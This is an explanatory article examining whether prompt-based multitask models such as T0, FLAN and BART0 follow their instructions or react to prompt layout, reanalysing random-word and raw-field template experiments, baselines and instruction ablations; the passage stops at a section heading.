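# Do prompt-based multitask models understand their prompts, or rely on surface format?

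## How multitask models are trained and tested with prompts

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing (pretraining) and may then train it further on examples of the work they want from it (fine-tuning). For years, they normally fine-tuned a separate copy for every task. Around 2021, several groups instead rewrote the data of dozens of tasks as ordinary written questions with written answers, then fine-tuned one pretrained model on the whole mixture. The result is called a multitask prompted model. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Webson, Raffel and colleagues, 2021) introduced one called T0, and *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) introduced another called FLAN. The method is an early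 form of instruction tuning, which means fine-tuning a language model on prompts paired with the desired responses.

Prompt-based multitask models can attempt tasks that were absent from their training, and researchers disagree about why. Some think the model reads the prompt as an instruction, much as a person would, while others think it reacts mainly to the format, meaning the layout, the answer choices and the words that stand for the labels. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) provided a test case in *Unsupervised Cross-Task Generalization via Retrieval Augmentation*. BART0, a smaller model of the T0 type, kept part of the benefit of templates when they were full of random words, but lost nearly all of it when given only the bare data fields. Interpreting this result requires some knowledge of how a prompt is turned into a score.

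### From raw fields to a scored answer

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. In other words, should someone who accepts the premise accept the hypothesis too? A standard test collection, Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE), contains this pair:

- premise: "No Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq Yet."
- hypothesis: "Weapons of Mass Destruction Found in Iraq."
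- label: 1, meaning "not entailed"

The premise and the hypothesis are the raw fields, the text of the data example with nothing added. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) use this same pair to explain why anyone would add text to the raw fields. (Webson also co-wrote the T0 paper.) A person who is shown the two sentences, asked for a 0 or a 1, and rewarded for correct answers will need many trials to work out the task, but can do it at once if the question is put in words.

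A prompt template is a fixed text with slots. One that Webson and colleagues used for RTE reads: Given {premise} Should we assume that "{hypothesis}" is true? Yes or no? Software fills the slots with the example's premise and hypothesis to produce the prompt. The template also comes with an ordered list of answers, "Yes" and "No", which the software uses to convert the label into text. Label 0 gives "Yes" and label 1 gives "No", so the correct response to the Iraq example is "No". *PromptSource* (Nayak, Sharma and colleagues, 2022), the paper on the tool that T0's contributors used to write templates, treats a template as a function that maps a data example to an input text and a target text.

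"Yes" and "No" here are the target words, which stand for the classes in the model's answer. Together they make up the label space, the set of answers the task allows. A three-class version of NLI might have the label space "yes", "maybe" and "no". An experimenter can change the template and the target words independently, for example by keeping the template but asking for "cat" and "dog" instead. Webson and Pavlick therefore count each combination of template and target words as a separate prompt.

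A language model could respond to the Iraq prompt with any text, such as "Not yet" or a paragraph on weapons inspections. Most studies in this field avoid this problem with rank classification, in which the evaluator computes the probability that the model assigns to each allowed answer as a continuation of the prompt and takes the most probable answer as the prediction. For example, if the model gave "Yes" a probability of 0.02 and "No" a probability of 0.05, the prediction would be "No", which is correct, and the 0.93 assigned to other continuations would be ignored. In practice, evaluators compare the logarithms of the probabilities, which gives the same order. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, scored multiple-choice tasks this way and gave the options in two-class tasks meaningful names, such as "True" and "False" instead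 of 0 and 1.

This procedure has a known weakness, which is that several strings can express the same answer and split the probability between them. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a man who wants to submerge himself in water. Only "Whirlpool bath" makes sense among the listed options, but a language model puts much of its probability on "Bathtub", which is not listed. The right option can then lose to a worse one that is a more common string. Longer answers are also at a disadvantage, such as "Not duplicates" against "Duplicates", because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its successive pieces. Brown and colleagues mostly corrected for length, but Webson and colleagues did not, for simplicity.

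One remedy is to list the possible labels in the prompt. Wei and colleagues append the allowed classes to every classification prompt so that the probability concentrates on those strings. Nayak and colleagues report that, in early experiments, prompts that left out the valid answers tended to do worse. But Webson and Pavlick often saw performance drop when they added hints such as "True or false?" to their templates, so the effect does not seem to be uniform.

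The scoring rule matters to the dispute about format. Rank classification restricts the model to the allowed labels, so even a model that doesn't understand the task gives a valid answer and is right about half the time on a balanced two-class test. Lin and colleagues instead let the model write its answer freely and count a match when the output equals the correct text or when one contains the other. A model that picks the right class but words it differently gets no credit. A prompt can therefore raise the score simply by eliciting answers in the right form, which may explain some of the apparent benefit of instructions.

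### Training on many tasks and testing on others

For T0, 36 contributors from 24 institutions wrote prompt templates. The main guideline was that a fluent English speaker with no experience of the task should be able to understand them. The collection had 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets. T0 was trained on 39 datasets, with an average of about eight templates each. Some templates reverse the task, for example by giving an answer and asking for a plausible question. The T0 team pooled and shuffled the examples from all the training datasets, limited the weight of the very large ones, and fine-tuned T5+LM, an 11-billion-parameter pretrained model, to produce the target text from the input text.

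The researchers then tested the model on kinds of task they had left out of training entirely: NLI, sentence completion, working out what a pronoun refers to, and telling apart the senses of a word. Leaving out only one NLI dataset would have been a much weaker test, because the model could have learned the task from another. They chose NLI partly because most people can do it without training.

Wei and colleagues followed a similar plan with 62 datasets in twelve clusters and ten templates per dataset. They trained a separate model for each cluster under test, so the FLAN model tested on NLI was trained on no NLI data. They also removed paraphrase detection from that model's training because they considered it too similar to NLI. T0 was trained on paraphrase detection, which matters because a paraphrase prompt also presents two short texts and requires a judgment about how they relate. Webson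 and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between tasks are fuzzy and that they sorted datasets by format rather than by the skill required. A task held out of training can therefore still share a layout with tasks the model was trained on.

Zero-shot testing gives a model a task that was absent from training, with no labelled examples of it, and success is called zero-shot transfer. Few-shot testing supplies a small number of labelled examples, which researchers use in two different ways. Brown and colleagues put the examples in the prompt, typically 10 to 100 of them, and leave the model's parameters unchanged. Webson and Pavlick mostly fine-tune the model on the examples, using from 4 to 256. Zero-shot testing shows more clearly whether a model uses its instructions, because the template is then the main clue to the task. With labelled examples, the model can learn the task from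 those, and a poor template may only slow it down.

A dataset with ten templates yields ten scores. Using labelled data to pick the best template would mean the test was no longer zero-shot, so Webson and colleagues report the median score over all templates, along with the spread.

### The benefit of a prompt is a difference

A score of 70% means little until one knows what the model would have scored otherwise. The benefit of a prompt is the score with the prompt minus some baseline score. When an experimenter damages the prompt, the natural question is how much of that benefit survives:

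share of the gain kept = (score with the altered prompt − baseline) ÷ (score with the full prompt − baseline)

A value of 1 means that altering the prompt does not reduce performance, and 0 means that the altered prompt does no better than the baseline. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), a study of strong models trained on the labels of weaker ones, uses the same ratio and calls it the "performance gap recovered".

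Take invented scores of 70 with the full prompt and 62 with its words scrambled. Three defensible baselines give three answers.

| Baseline | Baseline score | Gain, full prompt | Gain, scrambled prompt | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always giving the same answer | 50 | 20 | 12 | 60% |
| Same model, raw fields only | 54 | 16 | 8 | 50% |
| Model before multitask training, full prompt | 58 | 12 | 4 | 33% |

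Scrambling lowers performance by eight points in every row. Only the baseline changes, and a higher baseline makes the same loss look worse. The last row also measures something different from the others. Webson and colleagues compare T0 with T5+LM on identical prompts, which isolates the benefit of training. Isolating the benefit of the template's wording requires holding the model fixed and changing the text.

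The ratio is unreliable when the full prompt barely beats the baseline. With a baseline of 68 in the example above, the scrambled prompt would keep −300% of the gain. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) cautions that the ratio cannot be interpreted when the baseline beats the supposed ceiling. In one of its comparisons, the weak model scored 0.894 and the ceiling 0.891.

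Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, show how the choice of baseline can change the conclusion. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a 355-million-parameter model, on training sets of increasing size and measured how many extra examples a baseline needed to match a prompted model. On MNLI, a large NLI dataset, the prompted model had an advantage of about 3,506 examples over a conventional classifier, which has an added output layer and returns a class instead of a word. The second baseline used the same prompt template but replaced the target words with random first names. The original prompt's advantage over this baseline was 150 ± 252 examples, which is not detectable, so the prompt with random names kept about 96% of the gain over the classifier.

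On CB, an NLI dataset with only 250 training examples, prompts with nonsense words kept about 13% of the ordinary prompt's advantage over the classifier. Le Scao and Rush propose that with enough data the model learns what the odd words stand for and still benefits from the template. On RTE, the ordinary prompt's advantage was larger over the nonsense words (404 training examples) than over the classifier (282).

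Every score should be compared with what a system would get without reading the relevant input. For RTE, this baseline is 52.7%, the accuracy of answering "yes" to every item in the validation set. Holtzman and colleagues included a similar baseline in their experiments by ranking the answers with the question removed. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about passages, the smallest GPT-3 model they tested scored 62.2% without the question and 58.5% with it.

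### Two tests of understanding

Experiments on accuracy will not settle whether a language model can understand anything in the full sense of the word, but experiments can test whether the model's behaviour depends on what the prompt means. If it does, the model should behave similarly when only the form of the prompt changes, and differently when only the meaning changes.

Language researchers had paired tests of this sort before multitask prompted models existed. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrowed the idea from software testing. For a system that rates the sentiment of tweets about airlines, swapping one city name for another should leave the rating alone, while adding "You are lame." should not make it more positive. Neither check needs a labelled dataset, because each compares two outputs of the same system. Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring Intent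 Comprehension in LLMs*, turn the pair into a definition. Write π(· | p) for the model's distribution of responses to prompt p. Then:

- Consistency: if p and q express the same intent, π(· | p) = π(· | q).
- Sensitivity: if p and q express different intents, π(· | p) ≠ π(· | q).

Exact equality is too strict a requirement for a real model, so they also allow responses that are close. They measure how much of the variation in responses comes from intent, how much comes from phrasing, and how much is left over. In the five Llama and Gemma models they tested, intent typically accounted for a larger share of the variation in the larger models, though the gains were uneven and often modest.

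Tests of templates change the question asked about a pair of sentences. For the premise "A dog is asleep on the porch" and the hypothesis "An animal is on the porch", the questions "Should we assume that the hypothesis is true?" and "Are we justified in saying it?" are worded differently, but the answer to both is yes. The question "Can the premise be paraphrased as the hypothesis?" appears in the same place in the same layout, but the answer is no, because the hypothesis doesn't say that the animal is a dog or that it is asleep.

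Consistency alone is weak evidence that a model understands its prompts, because a model that always outputs "yes" is perfectly consistent. So is a model that ignores the template and judges entailment whenever it sees two sentences side by side, because sentence pairs usually call for something like that. This second model would be accurate on entailment tasks, but it would still judge entailment when asked to identify paraphrases. Sensitivity alone is also weak evidence, because a model whose answers change with any stray comma will also respond differently when the meaning changes.

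*One Perturbation Is Not Enough* (Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues, 2026) proves a mathematical version of this for systems that output a number that scales with their inputs. Showing that such a system uses all n of its inputs takes at least n independent kinds of change, and making one kind of change more drastic never substitutes for adding another. The paper's experiments use models that estimate speeds from video, so the theorem does not apply directly to prompts. The same confusion does arise with prompts, though, because after a single change to one input, a model that ignores that input looks the same as one that ignores all its inputs.

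Webson and Pavlick run the sensitivity test with several kinds of templates. Instructive templates describe the NLI task, while misleading ones describe a different task, such as judging whether the text is sports news. Irrelevant templates place an unrelated remark between the premise and hypothesis, such as how long to boil bonito flakes for stock. Null templates add no text to the premise and hypothesis. A model that follows the misleading templates should do badly at NLI. For example, one author checked 30 RTE training examples by hand and found 17 entailments but only one paraphrase, so a model that obeyed a template asking whether the sentences are paraphrases would answer "no" almost every time.

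Webson and Pavlick consider score differences between these families necessary but not sufficient for understanding. The absence of a difference is also ambiguous. A person might understand an instruction perfectly and still score no better with it, because the task is too hard or because they choose to disregard it. Task difficulty is a serious concern for models without instruction tuning at zero-shot, where every score is close to chance, so Webson and Pavlick give the model some labelled examples in most of their comparisons.

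Two templates can also have equal accuracy but give inconsistent answers. On a two-answer task, templates that each score 70% may agree on as few as 40% of the items, if they never get the same item wrong. Kunievsky and Evans therefore compare the responses directly, without considering whether they are correct.

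## An experiment with random-word templates and raw fields

Lin and colleagues ran their random-word experiment as a side test, in the appendix of a paper about improving a T0-style model's performance on an unseen task using only a few unlabelled examples. CrossFit, an older multitask system, had marked each task with a bare name, as in "amazon_review: best cast iron skillet you will ever buy." The model learns nothing from a new name, so CrossFit needed labelled examples of every new task. T0 and FLAN replaced the names with natural-language questions and could do without labels. Lin and colleagues believed this worked because the wording is meaningful and helps the model recall relevant skills.

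Their method, ReCross, makes the recall explicit by looking up old training examples that resemble the new task and training the model on them again. The template experiment tests how much that resemblance depends on the template, and which part of the template matters.

### How ReCross works

The smallest T0 model, with 3 billion parameters, was too large to fine-tune repeatedly on affordable hardware, so Lin and colleagues built BART0 from BART-large, a pretrained model with 0.4 billion parameters. BART has an encoder, which turns each token of the input (a word or piece of a word) into a vector, and a decoder, which writes the output. Lin and colleagues took at most 50,000 examples from each of T0's 36 training tasks, about 1.7 million in all, and fine-tuned the model for 22,000 steps. BART0 averaged 40.38 on ten unseen tasks, compared with 41.33 for the 3-billion-parameter T0.

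ReCross then adapts BART0 to one unseen task at a time:

1. The encoder converts all 1.7 million training examples, templates included, into vectors. The vector for an example x with n tokens is the average of the encoder's final-layer states, v(x) = (h₁ + … + hₙ) / n.
2. The encoder does the same for 16 unlabelled examples of the new task, the queries. For each query q, a search finds the training examples with the largest inner product v(q) · v(x). The 16 queries together bring in 1,024 candidates, 64 each.
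3. A second, more careful model, the reranker, reads each query joined to each candidate and scores the match. ReCross averages a candidate's scores over the queries and keeps the best 512.
4. BART0 trains on those 512 examples for two passes, in batches of four and with a very small learning rate. That comes to 256 small updates.
5. The updated model answers the test prompts of the new task.

A training example close to several queries can enter the candidate pool more than once. Lin and colleagues kept these repeats on purpose to give extra weight to the most relevant examples.

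Lin and colleagues had to create the examples of good and bad matches used to train the reranker, a fine-tuned RoBERTa-base model. They took a training task, treated it as if it were new, and retrieved candidates for it from the other tasks. They split the candidates into groups, fine-tuned a copy of BART0 on each group, and measured the copy's error on held-out examples of the chosen task. After reshuffling the groups several times, they labeled the candidates whose groups had the lowest average error as good matches and those whose groups had the highest as bad ones. The reranker learns from these labels which examples help, but it can only choose among those the encoder has already retrieved.

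### What retrieval adds before anyone alters a template

Lin and colleagues repeated the procedure five times for each task, with a different set of 16 queries each time. Full ReCross averaged 44.53, a gain of 4.15 points over BART0, with a standard deviation of 0.42 across the five rounds. Under exact matching, which gives no credit for partly matching text, the gain was 3.65 points.

Two controls help explain where the gain comes from. Training on 512 randomly chosen examples gave 39.13, slightly worse than BART0 with no extra training, so extra training does not help by itself. Retrieval with SentenceBERT, a separate model that places sentences of similar meaning near each other, gave 40.24, while retrieval with BART0's own encoder gave 43.57, even without the reranker. Lin and colleagues argue that the encoder's states reflect the reasoning skills an example calls for, whereas SentenceBERT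 mostly captures topic and meaning. Another possibility is that the encoder groups examples by how their prompts are laid out.

The gain is about as large as the gain from fine-tuning on labelled examples. BART0 averaged 44.55 when Lin and colleagues fine-tuned it on 16 labelled examples per task. The general approach also works outside their setup. *Data-Efficient Finetuning Using Cross-Task Nearest Neighbors* (Ivison, 2022) used 32 to 1,000 unlabelled examples of a target task to pick similar examples from T0's prompt collection. Models trained on 2% of the collection beat strong baselines trained on all of it by 3 to 30% on 12 of 14 datasets.

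The absolute scores are low, though. WiC, one of the ten tasks, asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. Guessing would score about 50%, while BART0 scored 46.7% and ReCross 50.6%. On PIQA, which offers two ways of doing an everyday physical task, ReCross scored 41.4%. A model that always gave one of the two options would have to be systematically wrong to score that badly, so many of BART0's replies probably match neither option. ReCross may therefore help partly by teaching the model to reply in an acceptable form. Retrieved examples could teach this if their own answers have that form, whatever their instructions mean.

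The results also come from a single small model. In a pilot, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the last few layers of the 3-billion-parameter T0 on examples that BART0's index and reranker selected, and found no improvement.

### What Lin and colleagues altered

For the template test, they kept the same setup and changed only the 16 query examples. In the raw-field version, they joined the elements of each data example with no template. In the random-word version, they kept the template but replaced its words with random ones, "to remove the semantic meaning".

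Take the earlier pair about the dog on the porch. An ordinary query would be: Given "A dog is asleep on the porch", should we assume that "An animal is on the porch" is true? Yes or no? The raw-field query would be the two sentences run together. A random-word query might read: Copper "A dog is asleep on the porch", window seldom by carrot that "An animal is on the porch" of green? (This one is invented.)

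The experiment used the garbled text only to search for training examples. The 512 examples that BART0 trained on came from the index with their normal templates and labels, and the test prompts were normal too. The experiment therefore gives direct evidence about which prompts lie close together in BART0's encoder, but only indirect evidence about how BART0 responds to the wording of a prompt it has to answer. A direct test has to alter that prompt itself, as Webson and Pavlick did with their irrelevant and null templates.

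The indirect evidence still has some value because the encoder that compares examples also reads prompts at test time. If it represents a nonsense template much like a real one, the decoder may have little to distinguish them by. But averaging all the token states into one vector discards a great deal, including any word order that the individual states don't encode. The decoder works from the full set of states, so it can use details that are lost in the average. The reranker also read the altered queries, although it was trained only on normal ones, so some of the damage may have come from the reranker instead of the encoder.

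Lin and colleagues describe the word replacement in one sentence and give one example. They do not state where the random words came from or whether all 16 queries shared the same ones. The README for their code covers the choice of retriever and the five rounds, but not the altered templates. Lin and colleagues also do not state whether they replaced answer choices written into the template, which matters a great deal. In the porch example, "Yes or no?" is part of the template, so a strict replacement would remove the answer choices along with the question. In a multiple-choice task, the options are part of the data and would remain.

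### The scores

The table gives each task's average over five rounds, except for plain BART0, which does not use the queries and so has only one score.

| Task | What it asks for | BART0 | Random retrieval | Full ReCross | Random-word queries | Raw-field queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI (round 3) | NLI on deliberately difficult pairs | 30.5 | 35.3 | 35.8 | 32.8 | 34.1 |
| CB | NLI, often on dialogue | 39.6 | 47.1 | 44.8 | 44.0 | 39.3 |
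| HellaSwag | Choosing the likeliest continuation | 39.4 | 33.8 | 47.3 | 35.4 | 35.7 |
| WiC | Same word sense or not | 46.7 | 41.0 | 50.6 | 47.3 | 46.9 |
| WSC | What a pronoun refers to | 57.9 | 52.5 | 61.5 | 57.3 | 52.3 |
| Winogrande | Filling a gap with one of two options | 51.1 | 52.7 | 55.5 | 54.8 | 52.3 |
| ARC Challenge | School science, multiple choice | 35.7 | 33.3 | 38.4 | 38.2 | 37.9 |
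| OpenBookQA | Elementary science, multiple choice | 34.4 | 28.7 | 39.6 | 38.6 | 36.1 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical know-how, two options | 36.1 | 37.0 | 41.4 | 42.2 | 39.8 |
| SQuAD v2 | Questions on a passage, some unanswerable | 32.4 | 29.9 | 30.6 | 30.1 | 30.7 |
| Mean | | 40.38 | 39.13 | 44.53 | 42.07 | 40.52 |

Measured against plain BART0 (40.38), random-word queries kept about 41% of the gain ((42.07 − 40.38) ÷ (44.53 − 40.38)), and raw-field queries kept about 3%. These shares depend on the choice of baseline.

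| Baseline | Baseline score | Full gain | Kept with random words | Kept with raw fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART0 | 40.38 | 4.15 | 41% | 3% |
| BART0, using the median round | 40.38 | 3.93 | 33% | 15% |
| BART0, without HellaSwag | 40.49 | 3.74 | 62% | 15% |
| Random retrieval | 39.13 | 5.40 | 54% | 26% |
| Random retrieval with a reranker | 37.00 | 7.53 | 67% | 47% |

Plain BART0 is the right baseline for deciding whether ReCross is worth running. Random retrieval is a better baseline for measuring what the template contributes to the search, because it includes the same extra training and removes only the information in the queries. The last row adds a reranker to random retrieval. *Unsupervised Cross-Task Generalization via Retrieval Augmentation* reports in its appendix that this lowered the score by about two points. The comparison is imperfect because that reranker was trained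 on randomly retrieved data and ReCross's was not, but the result weakens the claim that raw-field queries are no better than random.

Random words lowered the HellaSwag score by 11.9 points, to below plain BART0's. This drop is about half of the total loss over the ten tasks, 24.7 points. The HellaSwag score with random-word queries was also very unstable, with a standard deviation of 10.8 points across the five rounds.

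The 62% should not replace the 41%, because dropping a task after seeing its score can bias the result. When each task is left out in turn, the share kept with random words ranges from 30% (without PIQA) to 62% (without HellaSwag). For raw fields, the range is from −6% to 18%.

Lin and colleagues write that the boost is "largely preserved" when the template's words are random. Measured against plain BART0, however, random words removed more than half of the gain. The description fits only if the random-word condition is compared with raw fields alone, or if the gain is measured from the random-retrieval baseline, and even then only 54% of it remained.

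### How firm the differences are

The comparison between random words and raw fields has attracted the most interest because it seems to isolate the effect of layout. Random words score 1.55 points higher. The standard deviations across rounds are 1.5 for random words and 1.2 for raw fields, with five rounds each, so the standard error of the difference is √(1.5²/5 + 1.2²/5), or about 0.86. A Welch t-test, which allows for unequal variances, gives t ≈ 1.8, a p-value of about 0.11, and a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.4 to 3.5 points. The data are compatible with a sizeable advantage for random words and also with none.

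The rounds also overlap. The worst random-word round averaged 40.37, almost equal to plain BART0's score and below the median raw-field round (40.96). The best random-word round averaged 44.33, about level with the median round of full ReCross. If both conditions used the same five query sets, comparing them round by round would be a sharper test, but Lin and colleagues published only summary statistics.

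Comparing by task is no more decisive. Random words did better on seven of the ten tasks, but CB and WSC account for almost two thirds of the total advantage. The individual scores are also imprecise. Most tasks appear to have been scored on 1,000 test items, since the project's data page, USC INK Lab's *The ReCross datasets*, lists the evaluation files as "test-1000" and most of BART0's scores fall in steps of 0.1 points. A score of 40% on 1,000 items has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

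The 2.46-point difference between full ReCross and random words is clearer, with a p-value of about 0.02 on the same test. So the experiment gives stronger evidence that the right words help than that the layout helps, which is nearly the opposite of its usual reading. Random-word queries score 1.69 points higher than plain BART0, with a 95% interval of about −0.2 to 3.6. That interval runs from slightly below zero to 86% of full ReCross's 4.15-point gain over BART0.

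The comparison with full ReCross also needs two caveats. Random words remove meaning, but they also produce text unlike anything BART0 has read, so the search may fail because the query is strange. In addition, Lin and colleagues tried eight settings of ReCross, varying the number of queries, retrieved examples and candidates, and the one they used in the main experiment had the highest average. If they chose it for that reason, 44.53 is slightly high for a comparison with the altered queries, which had no such choice of settings. Going from 16 to 32 queries lowered the average by 2.0 points, and retrieving 256 examples instead of 512 lowered it by 3.7, so random words did about as much harm as a poor choice of settings.

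### What disappears with the template

Raw-field queries differ from ordinary ones in several ways at once, and the loss of the instruction's meaning is only one of them.

Concatenation removes the marks that separate fields, such as quotation marks, line breaks and headings like "Question". It also removes the list of choices. One of T0's HellaSwag templates labels the four possible endings (a) to (d), but any endings in the raw fields would run together without letters. The loss is greater in NLI, where the answer choices "yes", "no" and "maybe" appear only in the template and so disappear. Templates also select and order the fields, sometimes putting the question before the passage and sometimes after it.

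Raw-field queries also don't match the index. All 1.7 million training examples are wrapped in templates, and BART0's fine-tuning included no bare data. A raw-field query is therefore unlike the text BART0 was fine-tuned on, and its average vector may be unusual for that reason alone. A random-word query still has a template's length, punctuation and slots. This would explain an advantage for random words even if the encoder isn't especially sensitive to answer choices.

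Lin and colleagues cautiously guess that formatting matters to the gain, "for example the existence of parallel choices in some form". They did not test this, but their scores allow a rough check. ARC Challenge, OpenBookQA, PIQA and Winogrande include the answer options in their data, so the options remain when the template's words change. On these four tasks together, random-word queries kept 93% of ReCross's gain over BART0, and raw-field queries kept 50%. ANLI, CB and WiC have fixed answers such as "yes" and "no", as do many WSC templates. On these four tasks, random-word queries kept 38% of the gain, and raw-field queries did worse than plain BART0.

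This pattern fits the guess and is stronger than the overall averages suggest. HellaSwag is an exception. Its data also has four options, and its templates can list them, yet both kinds of altered query fell below plain BART0. Including HellaSwag lowers the share kept on the option tasks from 93% to 49%. The grouping was also chosen after seeing the results, which are only ten noisy scores. A proper test would add the missing pieces back to the raw fields one at a time, starting with the separators and then the list of choices, to see which restores the search.

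On the two NLI tasks, choosing examples by resemblance added nearly nothing on ANLI and did harm on CB. Full ReCross scored 35.8 on ANLI and 44.8 on CB, against 35.3 and 47.1 for random retrieval. Because the search gave hardly any benefit that a template could preserve, the experiment is least informative about NLI, the task researchers have most often used to test whether models understand prompts.

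### Cases where the encoder followed the layout

Lin and colleagues also looked at which examples the search retrieved when the queries had their normal templates. For WiC, the largest share, about 30%, came from QQP, where the task is to say whether two questions are duplicates. Both tasks present two short texts and ask whether something about them is the same. An encoder would make this match whether it grouped examples by skill or by layout, so matches like this cannot show which explanation is right.

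Mistaken matches are more revealing because the matched tasks share a layout but require different skills. SQuAD v2 presents a passage followed by a question. Most of the test prompts ask only whether the passage contains an answer, but the search mainly found tasks that require copying an answer out of a passage. ReCross scored below plain BART0 on this dataset, and the appendix attributes the failure to the shared layout of passage and question. Scores rose when Lin and colleagues excluded those copying tasks from the search.

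BART0 made a stranger error on CB. Many of CB's premises are conversations in which "A:" and "B:" mark the speakers, and most of the examples that the search retrieved were multiple-choice questions. After training on them, BART0 more often answered by copying part of the conversation. One prompt asked whether a statement followed from what the speakers had said and ended with "Yes, no, or maybe?", and BART0 replied with one of speaker A's lines. Lin and colleagues believe that it mistook the two speakers for two answer options. They did not test this, for instance by renaming the speakers, and BART0 may just have picked up a habit of copying from the multiple-choice examples. Either way, the prompt was a normal one that asked a clear question and listed the permitted answers, and BART0 gave an answer that the wording ruled out.

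## The view that models read prompts as instructions

BART0's mistake on CB came from one small model after an unusual form of extra training. The case that multitask prompted models do read their instructions rests mainly on larger models. In the T0 paper, Webson and colleagues describe this as the leading explanation of why prompts work, though they themselves remain "agnostic as to why prompts support generalization". The argument has three premises:

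1. In a zero-shot test, only the prompt tells the model which task to do.
2. After training on many prompted tasks, a model does better than before on kinds of task that were absent from the training.
3. If developers leave the instructions out of that training, much of the improvement disappears.

The natural conclusion is that the model works out the task from what the instruction says.

Translation is the clearest case in which a model needs the words of the prompt. An English sentence looks the same whether the user wants it in French, German or Romanian, so a model that ignored those words could not reliably produce the right language. Wei and colleagues tested translation into all three languages with a version of FLAN that had seen no translation data. On BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of overlap with human translations, it scored 32.9 into French, 25.4 into German and 16.7 into Romanian.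 LaMDA-PT, the 137-billion-parameter pretrained model that FLAN started from, scored 11.2, 7.7 and 3.5. FLAN must therefore use at least the name of the language. NLI is a weaker case, because two sentences followed by "Yes, no, or maybe?" already suggest the task.

### Gains on held-out tasks

Webson and colleagues found that T0 scored higher than T5+LM, the model it was trained from, on all 11 datasets from the four held-out kinds of task. T0 also matched or beat GPT-3, a model 16 times its size, on nine of the datasets. It beat GPT-3 on every NLI dataset, which T5+LM did not.

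The comparison with GPT-3 is less direct than the one with T5+LM, because Brown and colleagues published a score for only one prompt per dataset. Webson and colleagues ran GPT-3 on RTE with the ten prompts they had used for T0. The published prompt, which was one of the ten, scored 58.8% instead of the reported 63.5%. The other nine had a median score of 52.96%, about what a model would get by always answering "yes". Most of these prompts evidently helped GPT-3 little, although any fluent reader would understand them.

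The T0 team also tested T0 on 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection of unusual tests that includes logic puzzles and telling true statements from common misconceptions. At least one version of T0 beat every baseline model on 13 of them. These tasks are useful evidence because they resemble the training data less than NLI does, though each had only one prompt.

On HellaSwag, by contrast, T0's median score was lower with instructions (33.65%) than without them (57.93%). Wei and colleagues had suggested that instructions are "largely redundant" when a task amounts to finishing a passage, which is what language models already do. Consistent with this, FLAN beat LaMDA-PT on only three of seven such tasks. But redundancy only explains why an instruction might not help. It doesn't explain why T0 scored 24 points lower with instructions, since someone who understood a redundant instruction could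 still finish the passage.

If training teaches a model to use the meaning of prompts, then seeing the same task in many wordings should help, because the wordings share a meaning. Webson and colleagues varied the average number of prompts per training dataset. Training with one prompt per dataset already improved substantially on T5+LM. Increasing the average from 1 to 5.7 raised the median score on eight of the 11 held-out datasets and narrowed the spread of scores between test prompts on seven. Increasing it further to 8.03, by including prompts that reverse the task, raised the median on nine and narrowed the spread on eight. Adding more training datasets also raised scores but mostly did not narrow the spread, so it did not reliably make the models less sensitive to wording.

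Wei and colleagues got a different result from a similar experiment. Training with one, four or ten templates per dataset made almost no difference to FLAN, whereas using more datasets of each kind raised performance by almost 10%. The effect of model size also differed. Multitask training lowered scores on held-out tasks for Wei and colleagues' models of 8 billion parameters or fewer, while T0 gained even at 3 billion. Webson and colleagues suggest that their model's different pretraining and their more varied prompts could explain both discrepancies, but they tested neither explanation. One of their paraphrase prompts, for instance, is written in the voice of a Quora administrator who wants to merge duplicate questions.

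### Removing the instructions from training

Multitask training might help for reasons unrelated to instructions, such as giving the model practice at short answers. To check, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the same pretrained model on the same tasks in two other formats. In one, the model got only inputs and outputs, such as "The dog runs." and "Le chien court." In the other, a label such as "[Translation: WMT'14 to French]" came before each input (WMT'14 is a translation dataset). They tested the resulting models on four kinds of task held out from training.

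| Format in training | Format at test | NLI | Reading comprehension | Questions without a passage | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions (FLAN) | Instructions | 56.2 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 30.7 | 55.2 |
| Inputs and outputs only | Instructions | 50.5 | 58.2 | 25.5 | 15.0 | 37.3 |
| Dataset names | Instructions | 52.8 | 63.0 | 44.8 | 25.9 | 46.6 |
| Dataset names | Dataset names | 60.2 | 64.9 | 40.8 | 21.9 | 47.0 |
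| No multitask training (LaMDA-PT) | GPT-3's prompts | 47.0 | 60.9 | 35.9 | 10.0 | 38.5 |

The last row averages LaMDA-PT's scores on the same datasets. LaMDA-PT was tested with GPT-3's prompts because it does not respond to instructions. When asked to translate "The dog runs." into French, it continued with "The dog runs after the cat".

Training on bare inputs and outputs removed all of FLAN's gain over LaMDA-PT, leaving the average slightly below that baseline. Training with dataset names kept about half of the gain (49% with instructions at test, 51% with names). This is the strongest evidence in the 2021 papers for the third premise, but it has two limitations. The model trained on bare inputs was not given instructions until test, so part of its loss probably comes from the unfamiliar format. The model given names in both training and testing avoids this problem, so it is the fairer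 comparison. However, a name such as "Translation: WMT'14 to French" is itself a short instruction, so the experiment measures what a full sentence adds to a brief label.

On NLI, full sentences did not help. The model trained and tested with names scored 60.2, while FLAN scored 56.2. Wei and colleagues attribute this largely to CB, whose validation set has only 56 examples. The names model scored 83.9 on CB, while FLAN averaged 64.1 over its templates (its best template also reached 83.9). If the names model had scored 64.1 on CB, its NLI average would also be 56.2. In the other three columns, instructions scored 9 to 16 points higher than names.

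### Training on responses alone

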